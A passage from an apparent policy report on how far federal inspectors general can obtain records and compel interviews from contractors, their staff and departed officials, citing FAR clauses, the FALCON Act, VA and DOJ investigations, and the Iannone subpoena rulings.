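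A contractor must include the substance of the clause in any subcontract that is above the same value and lasts more than 120 days, and subcontractors must do the same with theirs. A subcontractor that finds fraud then reports it directly to the IG, so the main contractor cannot withhold or alter the information. This partly closes the gap that CIGIE described to the budget office. The requirement does not cover a subcontract worth $5 million, and the exemptions for small businesses and commercial products still apply further down the chain. If a subcontractor refuses to cooperate, the agency generally has to put pressure on the main contractor, because it has no contract with the subcontractor.

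### What happens to a firm that refuses

The clearest penalty is for hiding a crime. An agency can suspend a firm, which bars it from new federal contracts during an investigation, or debar it, which bars it for a fixed period, usually up to three years. It can do either if one of the firm's principals, such as an owner, officer or plant manager, knows of an offence and deliberately fails to report it in time. CustomsMobile's *Requirements* (2026), which reproduces a neighbouring section of the rules, shows that this applies whether or not the contract contains the ethics clause. A small or commercial supplier can therefore lose its federal business for concealing a fraud, even if its contract doesn't require it to help investigate one.

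Refusing an interview carries no comparable penalty. The contracting officer can treat the refusal as a breach of contract and, if it is serious enough, end the contract. The officer can also record it in the firm's performance evaluation, which other agencies read when they choose suppliers. The IG can recommend these steps, but only the agency can take them. An agency that depends on the firm has a reason to do nothing, particularly if the interview might embarrass the agency.

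### The right to read the books

The second clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), which agencies use in negotiated contracts. How many of the firm's records it opens to audit depends on how the firm is paid.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's actual costs, usually plus a fee. The contracting officer, or someone the officer authorises, can examine all the records behind the costs the firm claims and inspect the plants where the work takes place. The same rights apply to contracts that pay by the hour or adjust the price to the firm's results. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm gets the agreed sum whatever it spends, and the officer does not have that broad right to examine its costs.

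Some narrower rights apply to both kinds of contract. If the firm had to certify the accuracy of its cost figures during negotiations, auditors can check them against its records, including its notes and projections. They can also check the data behind any cost or performance report the contract requires. The firm must keep all this material available until three years after the final payment. Auditors have even less access under a fixed-price contract awarded by sealed bidding, without negotiation. The Federal Acquisition Regulation uses a different clause for those contracts, which lets auditors examine records mainly when the two sides later change the price.

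The standard audit clause doesn't mention IGs. The contracting officer's representative is often a specialist body such as the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which lost the Newport News case over internal audit reports. But whatever the auditors collect goes into the agency's files, so an IG can get much of a firm's cost data without contacting the firm.

The clause allows staff of the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to examine records directly related to the contract and interview "any current employee" about its transactions. Congress added the interview right in a defence law for the 2009 fiscal year, according to the Federal Register (2009). The clause gives an agency's own IG no explicit right to question a contractor's staff, so the IG has to rely on the ethics clause, which has exemptions and emphasises offences.

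Subcontractors must also accept the audit clause if their subcontract is worth more than the limit for simplified buying procedures and they either work on a cost basis, submit certified cost figures, or file reports that auditors can check. A fixed-price subcontract with none of these features does not pass on audit rights.

### How access changes with the type of agreement

The table compares the access that different kinds of agreement normally give. An IG can also subpoena documents in every case, though the firm has a better chance of resisting when it receives no federal money.

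| Agreement | Records | Interviews | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-reimbursement contract | The agency's auditors can see everything behind the costs the firm claims | The firm must give access to staff if the full ethics clause applies | The agency can refuse undocumented costs, end the contract, or suspend or debar the firm |
| Fixed-price contract | Auditors can see only the records behind certified cost figures and required reports | Same as for cost-reimbursement | The agency can end the contract, or suspend or debar the firm |
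| Commercial purchase | The Comptroller General can see records directly related to the contract | The IG has no standard right | The agency can end the contract, or debar a firm that hid a crime |
| Other transaction agreement | Mostly whatever the two sides negotiated | Whatever the two sides negotiated | The agency can use the remedies in the agreement, such as stopping payment |
| Energy Department laboratory contract | The government owns most records of the work | The department's rules require staff to cooperate with the IG | The department can reduce the contractor's fee or end the contract |
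| Grant | The IG can see any records relevant to the grant | The IG gets reasonable access to the recipient's staff | The agency can withhold money, reject costs or end the grant |
| Voluntary agreement without payment | Only what the firm agreed to share | Only what the firm agreed to | The agency can end the agreement |

Under ordinary contracts, the government generally has less access to a firm's information when the price depends less on what the firm spends. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid overpaying, since an agency that has agreed to a fixed price for a satellite has little reason to audit the firm's wage bill. But the pricing method is a poor guide to how much an IG needs to know about whether the satellite works.

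Commercial purchases give investigators little access to firms and their employees because the government is trying to act like any other customer. A 2009 Federal Acquisition Regulation rule, reproduced on the federal contracting website Wifcon, explains that the standard commercial terms let the Comptroller General audit the main contractor but not subcontractors. The law that gave the Comptroller General's staff the right to interview employees did not specify that it covered commercial purchases, and the standard commercial terms do not include that right.

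Other transaction agreements are harder to generalise about because they fall outside most federal procurement rules, including the FAR's standard clauses. The Department of Defense uses these agreements, often for prototypes, to attract companies that don't normally sell to the government and don't want its accounting requirements, including AI firms. Federal law requires the department to give the Comptroller General access to records in prototype agreements worth more than $5 million. But it exempts firms that have not accepted government audits in the previous year, and a senior contracting official can waive the requirement. The law doesn't require any access for IGs. An agency can still ask for the ethics clause, or something stronger, but the firm can refuse, and the agency may go without the clause to get the prototype.

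The government owns most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and companies or universities run them under long contracts that repay nearly all their costs. These contracts normally make the government the owner of the records the work produces, with exceptions such as personnel files and the contractor's own legal advice. So the department's inspector general can read most of a laboratory's technical files much as if the department's own staff had written them.

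The department also has a 2008 cooperation order that goes further than the FAR clauses. It directs laboratory contractors to ensure that their employees attend interviews with the IG and give sworn statements if asked. An IG can therefore question a physicist at a weapons laboratory, who is a private employee, nearly as easily as a civil servant. The arrangement works because the laboratory does almost nothing except federal work on a federal site. A company that did most of its business elsewhere would be much more reluctant to accept these terms.

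The government-wide grant rules expressly give IGs access to a recipient's relevant records and reasonable access to its staff for interviews. They also apply to organisations that receive part of the money from the main recipient. An IG can therefore have a clearer right to interview a university researcher working on a grant than to interview an engineer whose firm did the same research under a fixed-price contract.

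An IG has the least leverage when no money changes hands, such as when a company lends an agency its software for testing or lets officials watch an experiment. The agency's only real sanction is to end the arrangement, which the company may not mind. If an agency wants its IG to be able to question the company's staff, it has to ask for that before it signs.

### The rewrite of the regulation

The FAR is being completely rewritten for the first time. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the FAR Council, which maintains it, to keep only provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Agencies then began using new wording under "class deviations", which let them depart from the official text while the formal rulemaking continues.

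The ethics rules are almost unchanged so far. The Commerce Department (2025) told its contracting officers that the part of the FAR containing them remained "with minimal deletions". The rewritten text, in the Energy Department's *Improper Business Practices and Personal Conflicts of Interest* (2025), keeps the section on contractors' codes of conduct. In the March 2026 edition of the FAR, the official versions of the ethics and audit clauses still dated from November 2021 and June 2020, respectively.

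In June 2026 the FAR Council proposed to make the new wording permanent. Its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul Parts 3 and 49* (2026) includes a table confirming that the ethics clause, 52.203-13, covers commercial products and services, including off-the-shelf goods, and subcontracts for them. The clause already applied to commercial contracts, except for the paragraph with the duty of full cooperation. The council presumably intends to keep that exemption, because it said the changes would not require contractors to alter their systems. It is also considering renumbering every clause, so the ethics clause's number could begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2.

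The audit clause is less settled. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a tracker by the law firm Wiley, lists the parts on commercial purchases and negotiated contracts in the council's second set of proposals, from September 2026. It lists the last set for later in 2026. The council must consider public comments before any of the proposals become final.

A bigger change may come from which contracts agencies sign. Another order from April 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, and the council updated its text in July 2026 to carry out an order that favours fixed-price contracts. Both policies have sensible aims, such as lower costs and faster delivery, but they move spending towards the agreements with the weakest rights to records and interviews. An IG could therefore lose a lot of access even if neither clause changes.

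### The interview right of 2009

Congress has once given IGs a direct right to interview contractors' staff across a huge spending programme, in the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009. The Act paid for public works, research and other programmes in response to the recession. Agencies had to spend the money quickly and Congress expected fraud, so it wrote extra oversight into the law. The FAR included the interview right in an alternative version of its audit clause, which agencies put in contracts that used the Act's money.

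The alternative version allowed either the IG or the Comptroller General to examine the records of the contractor or any subcontractor, and to "interview any officer or employee" about transactions under the contract. The wording did not require suspicion of an offence or exempt small businesses. A firm that accepted the money knew from the start that an IG might ask to interview its staff.

The right to interview had limits. The Comptroller General could interview subcontractors' employees, but the IG could not, because the Act didn't give IGs that authority and the FAR did not add it. The right covered only IGs at establishments and designated federal entities under the 1978 Act, which would have left out the CIA's. The questions also had to be about "transactions". An engineer could hardly object to questions about hours billed or parts bought, but a firm might have objected to a long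 interview about whether a design was safe.

More fundamentally, the right applied only against the firm. The Act gave IGs no way to punish an employee who refused, and the clause imposed no duty on former employees. The provision was much weaker than a testimonial subpoena, and probably easier to pass because it created no new power to make an individual testify.

The Recovery Act's money has expired, and the FAR Council is proposing to delete the Act's whistleblower rules as obsolete. The alternative audit clause was still in the March 2026 edition of the FAR, although it had nothing left to apply to. It would need some changes to serve as a model for a new programme. Congress could extend the IG's interview right to subcontractors' employees, cover questions about performance and safety, and require the same terms in agreements outside the FAR. The last change is important because the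 clause would otherwise not apply to a programme run through other transaction agreements.

### The firm's promise and the engineer's choice

All these rights are limited because they come from a contract between the government and a company, and the company's employees are not parties to it. If an IG asks to interview an engineer, the company must make the engineer available and can order the engineer to attend, but the engineer can still refuse. The IG cannot get a court order to enforce the interview and can only complain to the company and the agency.

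A company can discipline or dismiss an engineer who refuses its instruction to talk to an investigator, and most private employers in the US have wide freedom to do so. The Fifth Amendment restricts the government, so it generally doesn't protect a private employee's job. Most people whose employer tells them to talk will therefore probably talk. Lying to a federal investigator is a crime even when the witness is not under oath.

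The threat of dismissal works best on the least important witnesses. A junior engineer who saw the false timesheets has a salary to protect and little to hide, but the manager who ordered them may face prison and would rather lose the job than give evidence. A company may also be less willing to dismiss a senior person whose answers could expose it.

An engineer who has left the firm can refuse to cooperate without penalty. The ethics clause requires access to "employees", and the Comptroller General's right covers only current ones. A company can only ask a former engineer to help. Some companies make departing staff promise to cooperate with later investigations in return for severance pay, but an IG cannot enforce that promise because it is made to the company. An agency could require its contractors to put such a term in their employment contracts, which would give the company some leverage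 over former staff if it were willing to sue them.

A contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for telling an IG about what the employee reasonably believes is gross waste, a violation of law related to the contract, or a serious danger to public health or safety. The rewritten rules that the Energy Department published also bar agencies from funding firms that use certain internal confidentiality agreements. An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the IG, who investigates. The agency head has 30 days after receiving the IG's report to decide, and can order the firm to reinstate the employee with back pay.

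These rules do not cover contractors for the Department of Defense, NASA and the Coast Guard, which have a separate whistleblower statute. They also exclude disclosures about intelligence activities by intelligence contractors' employees, who have to rely on other laws. They create no new right to disclose classified information. An engineer on a classified project therefore has more to work out before reporting a concern, and an IG who can't compel the engineer to testify depends on the engineer coming forward.

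### A bill to make contractors answer

On 21 October 2025 Representative Robert Garcia of California introduced H.R. 5799, the *Fast Action for Lawful Compliance with Oversight Needs Act of 2025* (FALCON Act), which would turn these contractual promises into a legal duty. It would require federal employees, grant recipients and contractors to comply with an IG's request within 60 days. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the bill's sponsors were responding partly to the Trump administration's removal of IGs and said they wanted "real consequences for anyone who blocks their investigation".

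The biggest change for contractors would be in who has to cooperate. According to Congress.wiki's description of the Senate version, the duty would cover contractors and subcontractors "at any tier". Going by the published summaries, small businesses and commercial suppliers would have to respond just as large defence manufacturers do, and a $5 million subcontract would no longer be exempt. The 60-day deadline would also replace the ethics clause's vaguer requirement to respond in a "timely" way.

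Whether the duty would extend to interviews is less clear. LegisTrack's summary, *FALCON Act of 2025*, lists them among the requests that contractors would have to answer. Congress Docket describes the covered requests as those for information, access or assistance under section 406, which also contains the subpoena power. Since that section has never let most IGs compel a contractor's employee to talk, a firm could argue that it doesn't cover interviews. A company working under an other transaction agreement might also argue that it is not a contractor. If Congress wants the duty to cover interviews, it would do better to name them in the text and define who counts as a contractor.

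Penalties under the bill could include suspension or removal for a federal employee and loss of a contract for a firm. But the agency head or the President would decide whether to impose them, so the bill keeps the main weakness of the present system. An agency head who does not want an investigation to succeed could decline to punish a firm that obstructs it. To discourage this, the IG would have to report any refusal to cooperate to Congress and the agency's leadership within 30 days of identifying it, naming the person or firm and the subject of the request. A company seeking more federal work may care about being named. The report would mean little to a former employee, and the published summaries do not include former employees among the people who would have to answer.

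The House referred the bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and PolicySoup's *FALCON Act of 2025* still lists it there. Garcia's 15 cosponsors were all Democrats in a House with a Republican majority. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also backs the bill, MeriTalk reported. If both chambers have not passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

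## What changes when an official leaves government

A federal official has a personal duty to cooperate with an inspector general (IG), and the agency can dismiss anyone who ignores it. That duty ends when the official leaves the job, and most IGs then have only weak ways to persuade them to talk. An engineer at a private firm can also refuse an interview, because the duty to cooperate belongs to the employer.

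### Why a current employee has to answer

Each agency sets out the duty in its own rules. Justice Department employees "have a duty to, and shall, cooperate fully" with the department's OIG. They must answer truthfully even if their answers could lead to their dismissal, and the department can remove them if they refuse. The VA requires its staff to testify "freely and honestly" in employment and disciplinary cases. Smith's *Failure to Cooperate After Receiving Kalkines Rights Can Lead to Removal*, written for the postal supervisors' association, reminds members that postal workers must cooperate with any postal investigation.

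The Fifth Amendment complicates these rules because the employer asking the questions is also the government that might prosecute. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers accused of fixing traffic tickets had to answer questions or lose their jobs. They answered, and prosecutors used the answers to convict them. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions because the threat of dismissal had compelled the officers to speak.

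An investigator therefore has to choose before the interview between threatening dismissal and keeping the answers for a prosecution. Two standard warnings tell the employee which choice the investigator has made. *Interrogating Government Employees*, a recorded discussion between Knerly and Solari, two instructors who train federal investigators, describes both. The Garrity warning's name is confusing because investigators give the warning to avoid what happened in *Garrity*. The Kalkines warning is named after a 1973 decision of the U.S. Court of Claims, which held that an agency can remove an employee for staying silent only after explaining both the threat of dismissal and the protection for the employee's answers.

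| | Garrity warning | Kalkines warning |
|---|---|---|
| Must the employee answer? | No | Yes |
| Can the agency punish silence? | Not silence alone | Yes, up to dismissal |
| Can prosecutors use the answers? | Yes | No, and they cannot use evidence derived from them either |
| Can the agency use the answers for discipline? | Yes | Yes |
| When do investigators use it? | When the answers might support criminal charges | When they foresee only workplace discipline |

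A Kalkines warning can seriously damage a criminal case, although an employee who lies after receiving one can still be prosecuted for the lie. For this reason, Knerly and Solari advise investigators to consult a supervisor and a federal prosecutor before giving the warning. As a result, employees have the firmest duty to speak when the suspected misconduct is fairly minor, and can often stay silent when it looks like a crime. In the most serious cases, resigning may therefore change less than it seems to.

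### How a resignation removes the penalty

*A Report of Misconduct by Former DOJ* (2021), from the Justice Department's IG, documents one such departure almost hour by hour, though the public version hides the official's name and the dates. One of the IG's lawyers told the official by phone that he or she was a subject of a misconduct inquiry and asked for an interview. The official asked about the inquiry's scope and promised to check a calendar, but never proposed a date.

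After several messages went unanswered, the IG ordered the official to appear and attached a Kalkines form. The official wanted about a week to consult a lawyer, so the IG postponed the interview, then postponed it again because of the official's other commitments. The new date was the day before the official's last day at the department.

The afternoon before the interview, the official's lawyer wrote that there was no time for it that week but the official was open to an interview after leaving government. Two of the IG's lawyers went to the conference room anyway, and nobody came. When they tried to arrange the later interview, the official's lawyer replied that the official did not believe there was anything to discuss.

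The IG found that the official had committed misconduct by missing the compelled interview. The official could have remedied this by talking to the IG later but chose not to, and the IG could do nothing more to get the testimony.

The threat of dismissal loses its force before an official leaves. An agency normally has to give a career employee 30 days' notice of removal, so it can hardly dismiss someone who is leaving in two weeks. Skipping an interview just before leaving breaks a rule and declining one afterward does not, but the consequences are about the same.

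### Four reviews at the Department of Veterans Affairs

*Statement of Christopher A. Wilber* (2021) gives the most detailed public account of what investigators lose when an official leaves government. In it, the senior lawyer in the VA inspector general's office described four reviews to a Senate committee.

At Tomah, Wisconsin, a VA dentist's improper sterilisation practices potentially exposed 592 veterans to bloodborne infections. The dentist and the chief of dental services left during the review and declined interviews. The IG could still establish the potential exposure, but could not fully examine how the hospital had supervised the clinic or find every reason its leaders had not known about the practices.

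The review at Biloxi, Mississippi, had a similar gap. Hospital leaders hired a chest surgeon in 2013 although they knew the surgeon had malpractice problems and had given up a state medical licence to avoid a disciplinary case. The VA removed the surgeon in 2017 without following the required process, so it could not report the surgeon to the national database of such cases. The surgeon's file documented these failures, and investigators found more weaknesses in the hospital's oversight when they checked the files of 50 other clinicians. But the leaders who approved the hiring had left before anyone could interview them, so the IG could not ask why they had thought it acceptable.

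The inspector general wanted to question a radiologist, paid by fee, who had worked at a hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, for six months in 2014. The radiologist's supervisor eventually rated the work unsatisfactory, and dozens of scans had not been read properly. The hospital did not alert regional leaders until 2018, after the radiologist had left.

The argument that the IG lost useful testimony at Asheville is less convincing. In *Statement of Christopher A. Wilber*, Wilber (2020) first described the case to Congress and said the radiologist could have helped explain how the failures went undetected. A year later he said the testimony could have helped the IG judge whether the VA and medical regulators needed to do more. Both are possible, but the supervisor would probably have known more than the radiologist about why nobody checked the radiologist's work.

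In the fourth case, the VA ranked 37 companies' responses in 2017 to a request for ideas on stopping fraud and waste. A former employee allegedly obtained the rankings and offered to help two of the companies win contracts. He declined to talk, and the IG closed the case for lack of evidence. According to Wilber, the man's testimony might have supported a criminal referral. But a power to compel testimony might not have helped, because he could have claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege against incriminating himself. Faster interviews of departing staff would not have reached him either, since he had apparently left the VA before the alleged offer.

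Wilber later told the Air Force Times about a worse case, in which a key figure resigned during the inquiry into the murders of patients at the VA hospital in Clarksburg, West Virginia. Wilber said the IG wanted to understand the root causes and was not trying to put that person in jail.

Wilber chose these examples to persuade Congress to give his office more power, and they don't show how often former staff refuse. In the three hospital reviews, though, the records and remaining witnesses were enough to show that something had gone badly wrong. The IG mainly lacked an explanation from the people who had allowed it to happen.

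### The Bogue investigation

Charmain Bogue ran the VA office that distributes education benefits to veterans, which totaled nearly $12 billion in fiscal year 2020. Her husband was a paid consultant to Veterans Education Success, a nonprofit that regularly had business before her office. In April 2021, Senator Charles Grassley asked the VA inspector general to investigate a possible conflict of interest. VA OIG published its findings in *Former Education Service Executive Violated Ethics Rules and Her Duty to Cooperate* (2022).

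Bogue gave an interview that April and began a second on 8 December, after family leave. According to the IG, she disputed whether questions were relevant, refused to answer some and gave repetitive answers to others. The two sides agreed to finish the interview on 27 December. On 21 December she gave notice that she would leave on 15 January, and two days later her lawyer told the IG that she would not participate further. The IG did not learn of the resignation until 5 January.

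Her lawyer argued that the IG could not compel her to talk without a Kalkines warning. The IG answered that the VA's rule required her to attend, that she could claim the Fifth Amendment privilege against particular questions, and that only the Justice Department could grant immunity. The IG seems to have been right about attendance. But the VA's rule excuses employees from giving evidence against themselves when a crime is possible, so she might have attended and refused to answer the most important questions.

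Much of the rest came from documents, including records the IG had subpoenaed from the group and her husband's firm. Her financial disclosure forms described his business incorrectly, an error she said was inadvertent and later corrected. In November 2020 she had emailed her résumé to the group's president with the words "Use what you need." On the next business day the president began recommending her to congressional staff for a political appointment. Bogue said she had only wanted feedback. The IG did not have to decide whether to believe her, because asking the group even for feedback and then working on its requests broke the rule on apparent conflicts.

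The IG could not determine whether Bogue had used her office for private gain. In an email, the group's president wrote that Bogue and her husband had pressed her not to end his contract immediately after critical press coverage. Bogue denied it. Investigators also wanted to know why the husband's last payment was larger than his usual monthly fee. The husband and the president could have answered both questions, but they refused interviews, and neither worked for the VA. Most of this evidence would have been missing even if Bogue had stayed in her job.

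By 2023 Congress had given the VA's inspector general temporary power to subpoena testimony, and Grassley wrote to him again about the Bogue case. In his reply (VA OIG, 2023), he acknowledged that another interview with Bogue might have produced more information but considered the findings well supported. He did not want to reopen questions about a former employee's conduct more than two years earlier. He also had to be careful because the new power did not cover witnesses in criminal proceedings, and the allegations might involve crimes.

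### The dismissed US attorneys

In 2006 the Justice Department told nine US attorneys to resign, and members of Congress asked whether it had done so to influence particular prosecutions. The department's IG and its Office of Professional Responsibility, which handles misconduct by the department's lawyers, investigated together. Their report, *An Investigation into the Removal of Nine U.S. Attorneys in 2006* (2008), draws on about 90 interviews. Many former officials agreed to be interviewed, including Alberto Gonzales, who was attorney general at the time of the removals, and several former White House staff.

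Others refused to be interviewed, including Karl Rove, President Bush's political adviser; Harriet Miers, the former White House counsel; and Monica Goodling, the department's former liaison with the White House. Miers's lawyer worried that an interview might weaken her grounds for refusing to testify to Congress. Senator Pete Domenici, who had allegedly wanted one of the prosecutors removed, offered written answers through his lawyer, but the investigators turned this down as unreliable.

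Resignation explains only some of these refusals. Domenici was still a senator, and Rove and Miers had worked for the White House, so the Justice Department's rules on cooperation had never applied to them. The White House also withheld its internal emails. It eventually released a chronology of the removals so heavily redacted that the investigators called it "virtually worthless as an investigative tool".

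Documents still settled some disputed points. The department had not at first included Todd Graves, the US attorney in western Missouri, among the prosecutors removed under its plan. Investigators found his name on a removal list from January 2006 and learned that the official who asked him to resign had used the same script as with the other eight. They concluded that Graves had also been removed under the plan.

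But no document recorded why the department wanted him out. DOJ OIG's *An Investigation into the Removal of Nine U.S. Attorneys in 2006* also attributed the lack of an answer to Goodling's refusal and to Kyle Sampson, the attorney general's former chief of staff, who said he could not remember the reason. Compelling a witness to attend does not help much if the witness has forgotten, or claims to have.

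The DOJ OIG believed it had uncovered most of the facts about most of the removals, but gaps remained because key witnesses had refused to be interviewed. It recommended that a specially appointed counsel continue the work. Attorney General Michael Mukasey appointed Nora Dannehy, a federal prosecutor, who could use a grand jury to compel those witnesses to testify. In 2010 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges.

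### Officials who are hard to classify

A person who moves to another agency is still a current employee, but the duty to cooperate may be much harder to enforce. Kristi Noem is a recent example. President Trump removed her as Homeland Security secretary in March 2026, after members of both parties criticised the department's contracts, including a $220 million advertising campaign. CNN's Alvarez, Cohen and Williams, citing two unnamed sources, reported in *DHS internal watchdog launches investigation into handling of contracts under Noem, Lewandowski* that the IG was examining how the department had handled contracts, including Noem's involvement. The IG's office would not confirm this.

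Noem had told Congress that the advertising contracts were legal and competitively awarded. Her successor later told a House committee that the IG had multiple active investigations (Hesson and Shepardson, 2026, *US Homeland Security cancels most pending Noem-era contracts after review*). By then Noem had become a special envoy at the State Department. CBS News later reported in *Kristi Noem no longer serving as Trump envoy to Shield of the Americas* that she had lost that role but still worked at the department.

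There is no report that Noem has refused an interview. If an official in her position did, Homeland Security could not discipline them because they would now work for the State Department. Homeland Security's IG could ask the State Department for help, and the secretary of state or the President would decide whether the refusal had any consequences. Rules requiring cooperation may not apply across agencies either. The Justice Department's regulation, for instance, requires cooperation with the Justice Department's own investigators.

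In the Congressional Record's *Strengthening Oversight for Veterans Act of 2021* (2022), Representative David Trone complained that people were evading the VA's IG by retiring or moving to other agencies. But the bill he was supporting did not allow subpoenas for the testimony of "any current Federal employee", so it would cover a VA manager who retired but not one who took a job at the Department of Labor. The exclusion makes sense only if current employees have to answer every agency's IG, which is far from clear.

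Temporary advisers raise a different difficulty. Corey Lewandowski, a longtime Trump aide, worked for Noem as a special government employee, a category for people who generally serve no more than 130 days in any 365. A department spokesperson said he was unpaid and had no role in approving contracts, according to Newsmax's *House Dems Escalate Probe Into Lewandowski DHS Role* (2026). Special government employees have a duty to cooperate while their appointments last. But the threat of losing an unpaid, short-term post is mild, and the appointment may end before an auditor has chosen which contracts to review.

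Lewandowski left in March and became a private consultant, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *Chasing Side Deals, Flexing Influence*. The inquiry continued after he left. According to CBS News' *DOJ investigating Trump ally Corey Lewandowski over role at DHS, sources say*, the IG sent findings to the Justice Department, which began looking into whether he had used his position for financial gain. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged him. An IG can base such a referral on contracts, messages and other people's accounts.

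When a former official goes to work for the contractor under review, the IG regains some of the leverage it lost when the official resigned. Wilber told the Senate that his office could already compel contractors to speak, citing the ethics clause in federal contracts. That overstates the clause, which requires the firm to give access to its staff, including any former officials it hires, but doesn't bind employees individually.

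This works only if the firm's contract includes the duty of full cooperation, which does not apply to small businesses or commercial suppliers. The former official could also object that the clause covers the firm's conduct and not decisions the official made in government. That objection would be weak if the IG were investigating whether the official steered the contract to a future employer, because that is a possible offence in connection with the contract. The clause would not help if the official joined a competitor or a law firm instead, or had since left the contractor.

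### What an IG can still use

An IG can publish a former official's refusal to cooperate. In the 2021 Justice Department case, the IG's lawyer warned the official that an OIG report would mention the refusal, that the official would not see the draft findings in advance, and that an interview was the chance to explain certain records. The official still refused, and the public version of the report omitted the official's name, which limited the embarrassment. The VA's IG identified Bogue by name and put her failure to cooperate in the report's title, which is a heavier penalty for someone who hopes for another public job.

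If an employee resigns while under investigation, including by an IG, and the investigation ends with an adverse finding, the agency must put a permanent note in their personnel file. Congress added this requirement in 2016, in section 3322 of title 5. The former employee can respond before the note is added and can appeal afterwards to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes.

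The note is a modest deterrent because it matters mainly to someone who wants to return to government, and the section does not cover the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top managers to which Bogue belonged. The note also requires an adverse finding, and there is none to record if a former official's silence leaves the IG without enough evidence, unless the official also broke the rules by refusing an interview before leaving.

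Security clearances matter more to people in defence and intelligence, who often need one for their next job. Former officials lose access to classified information when they leave, but a new agency or contractor can usually restore it within two years without a fresh investigation. Under government guidelines, refusing to answer investigators' questions about the clearance itself counts against an applicant. Refusing to meet an IG is less directly relevant, but officials could treat it as a sign of poor judgement, especially if the person was still employed at the time.

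The IG does not control clearances, and an agency may not want to act against a former colleague. If agencies did withdraw clearances to force people into interviews, they could also use that excuse to withdraw a critic's clearance.

Exit agreements might be more useful. An employee who simply resigns has no reason to sign one, because the agency normally cannot refuse the resignation. If a departing employee wants something, such as a buyout or the settlement of an employment dispute, the agency could require them to cooperate with the IG for several years and to repay the money if they refuse. Because the promise would be made to the agency, the agency would have to enforce it, even if the testimony was likely to embarrass its leaders. No government-wide rule requires agencies to ask for such a promise. Agencies cannot use the threat of losing a pension, since the government can withhold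 one only for a few serious offences, such as espionage.

The simplest improvement would be to require the agency to tell the IG as soon as a person under investigation gives notice. In Bogue's case, that would have given the IG about two more weeks while she was still on the payroll. IGs can also interview subjects earlier, before they have had time to arrange another job. But investigators would then have read fewer of the documents and might need to ask more questions later, which a subject who had since resigned could refuse to answer.

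## The offices that can compel testimony

Only a testimonial subpoena can legally require a former official to talk, though the risk of a bad report or a lost security clearance may persuade one to. The Inspector General Act does not give inspectors general (IGs) this subpoena power, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that an agency head cannot delegate their own to an IG. Congress has since given the power to a few offices, on different terms each time. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has published the most detailed record of using it. The VA IG served six testimonial subpoenas in the first 28 months and had to go to court over one of them.

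### Why the Energy Secretary could not lend his power

In spring 1978, news reports claimed that Department of Energy employees had leaked information to John Iannone, who worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The reports drew on a memo to his supervisors in which Iannone described receiving drafts of policy statements, rules and messages to Congress before their release, and suggested that he had influenced several of the department's decisions. A Senate committee held hearings, and the department's IG, J. Kenneth Mansfield, opened an investigation.

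Iannone knew who had given him the drafts, but as a private employee he had no duty to cooperate. Mansfield subpoenaed him to testify three times, and each time Iannone stayed away, citing other commitments. The government asked a judge to enforce the third subpoena, which Mansfield had served on 6 July 1978.

The government claimed that Mansfield had the power from two sources. One was the subpoena paragraph in the 1977 law that created the department, worded almost the same as the paragraph most IGs use today. The other was a delegation from the Secretary of Energy. The 1977 law gave the Secretary the same powers as the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel witnesses, and allowed him to delegate his functions to the department's officials. In June 1978, the Department of Energy's *Delegation Order No. 0204-22* gave the IG the Secretary's subpoena functions for the alleged leaks to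 Iannone and related matters.

In *United States v. Iannone* (1978), Judge Oberdorfer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments within a month. He noted that Congress had said so plainly in other statutes when it wanted to let officials compel testimony. He also thought that the Secretary's borrowed power covered only the regulation of business, as the Federal Trade Commission's did, and that a leak inquiry was not regulation. He declined to read either provision broadly because compelled testimony under oath was, he wrote, "a power capable of oppressive use".

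The government appealed and lost again in August 1979, when the D.C. Circuit decided *United States v. Iannone*. Judge Robb agreed that the IG's own paragraph covered only documents. It mentions "all information", but Robb read that phrase in light of the list that follows, which he took to mean written material. He found a striking contrast with the law on the department's predecessor, the Federal Energy Administration, in which Congress had expressly let the administrator subpoena "the attendance and testimony of witnesses". Congress had left those words out of the IG's paragraph.

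Robb rejected the Secretary's delegation for a different reason from Oberdorfer's. Congress had decided how much power the IG should have, and the Secretary could not add to it. The Secretary could delegate to agents who carried out the department's daily work under his direction. The IG was not one of them, because he was an independent officer whom only the President could remove.

Robb also considered agencies other than the Energy Department. By then the 1978 Act had given IGs in twelve of them the same subpoena power. If agency heads could share their own powers with IGs, an IG's reach would depend on the powers of that agency's head. The Secretary of Energy could compel witnesses, for example, but the Secretary of Commerce could not.

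On Oberdorfer's reading, nobody in the department could have used the Secretary's power to question Iannone about leaks. Robb's reading leaves open whether the Secretary could have sent another official to do it. But that official would have worked for the head of the department that leaked the drafts, which is the conflict of interest that Congress created IGs to avoid.

The court's reading of the IG's own paragraph depends heavily on what Congress left out, and Oberdorfer admitted that the legislative history was inconclusive. Neither judge separately discussed the word "answers", which also appears in the list. But the timing supports their reading, because Congress passed the Inspector General Act in October 1978, two months after Oberdorfer found the same wording insufficient to compel testimony. Its members may not have noticed the case, but anyone who had would have known to add a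 few words about testimony.

### Four grants with different terms

Congress has since added those words for some offices. The table compares the main grants of authority. The Congressional Research Service compared the Defense, pandemic and VA powers in 2023 and found that the VA's power had the most restrictions.

| Office | Who can be called | Notice to the Attorney General | Can the Attorney General veto it? | Expiry |
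|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense IG | Anyone except federal employees | Seven days before issuing | No | None |
| Department of Health and Human Services IG | Any witness, but only in investigations that could lead to certain civil penalties | None | No | None |
| Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) | Anyone except federal officers and employees | None | No | 30 September 2034 |
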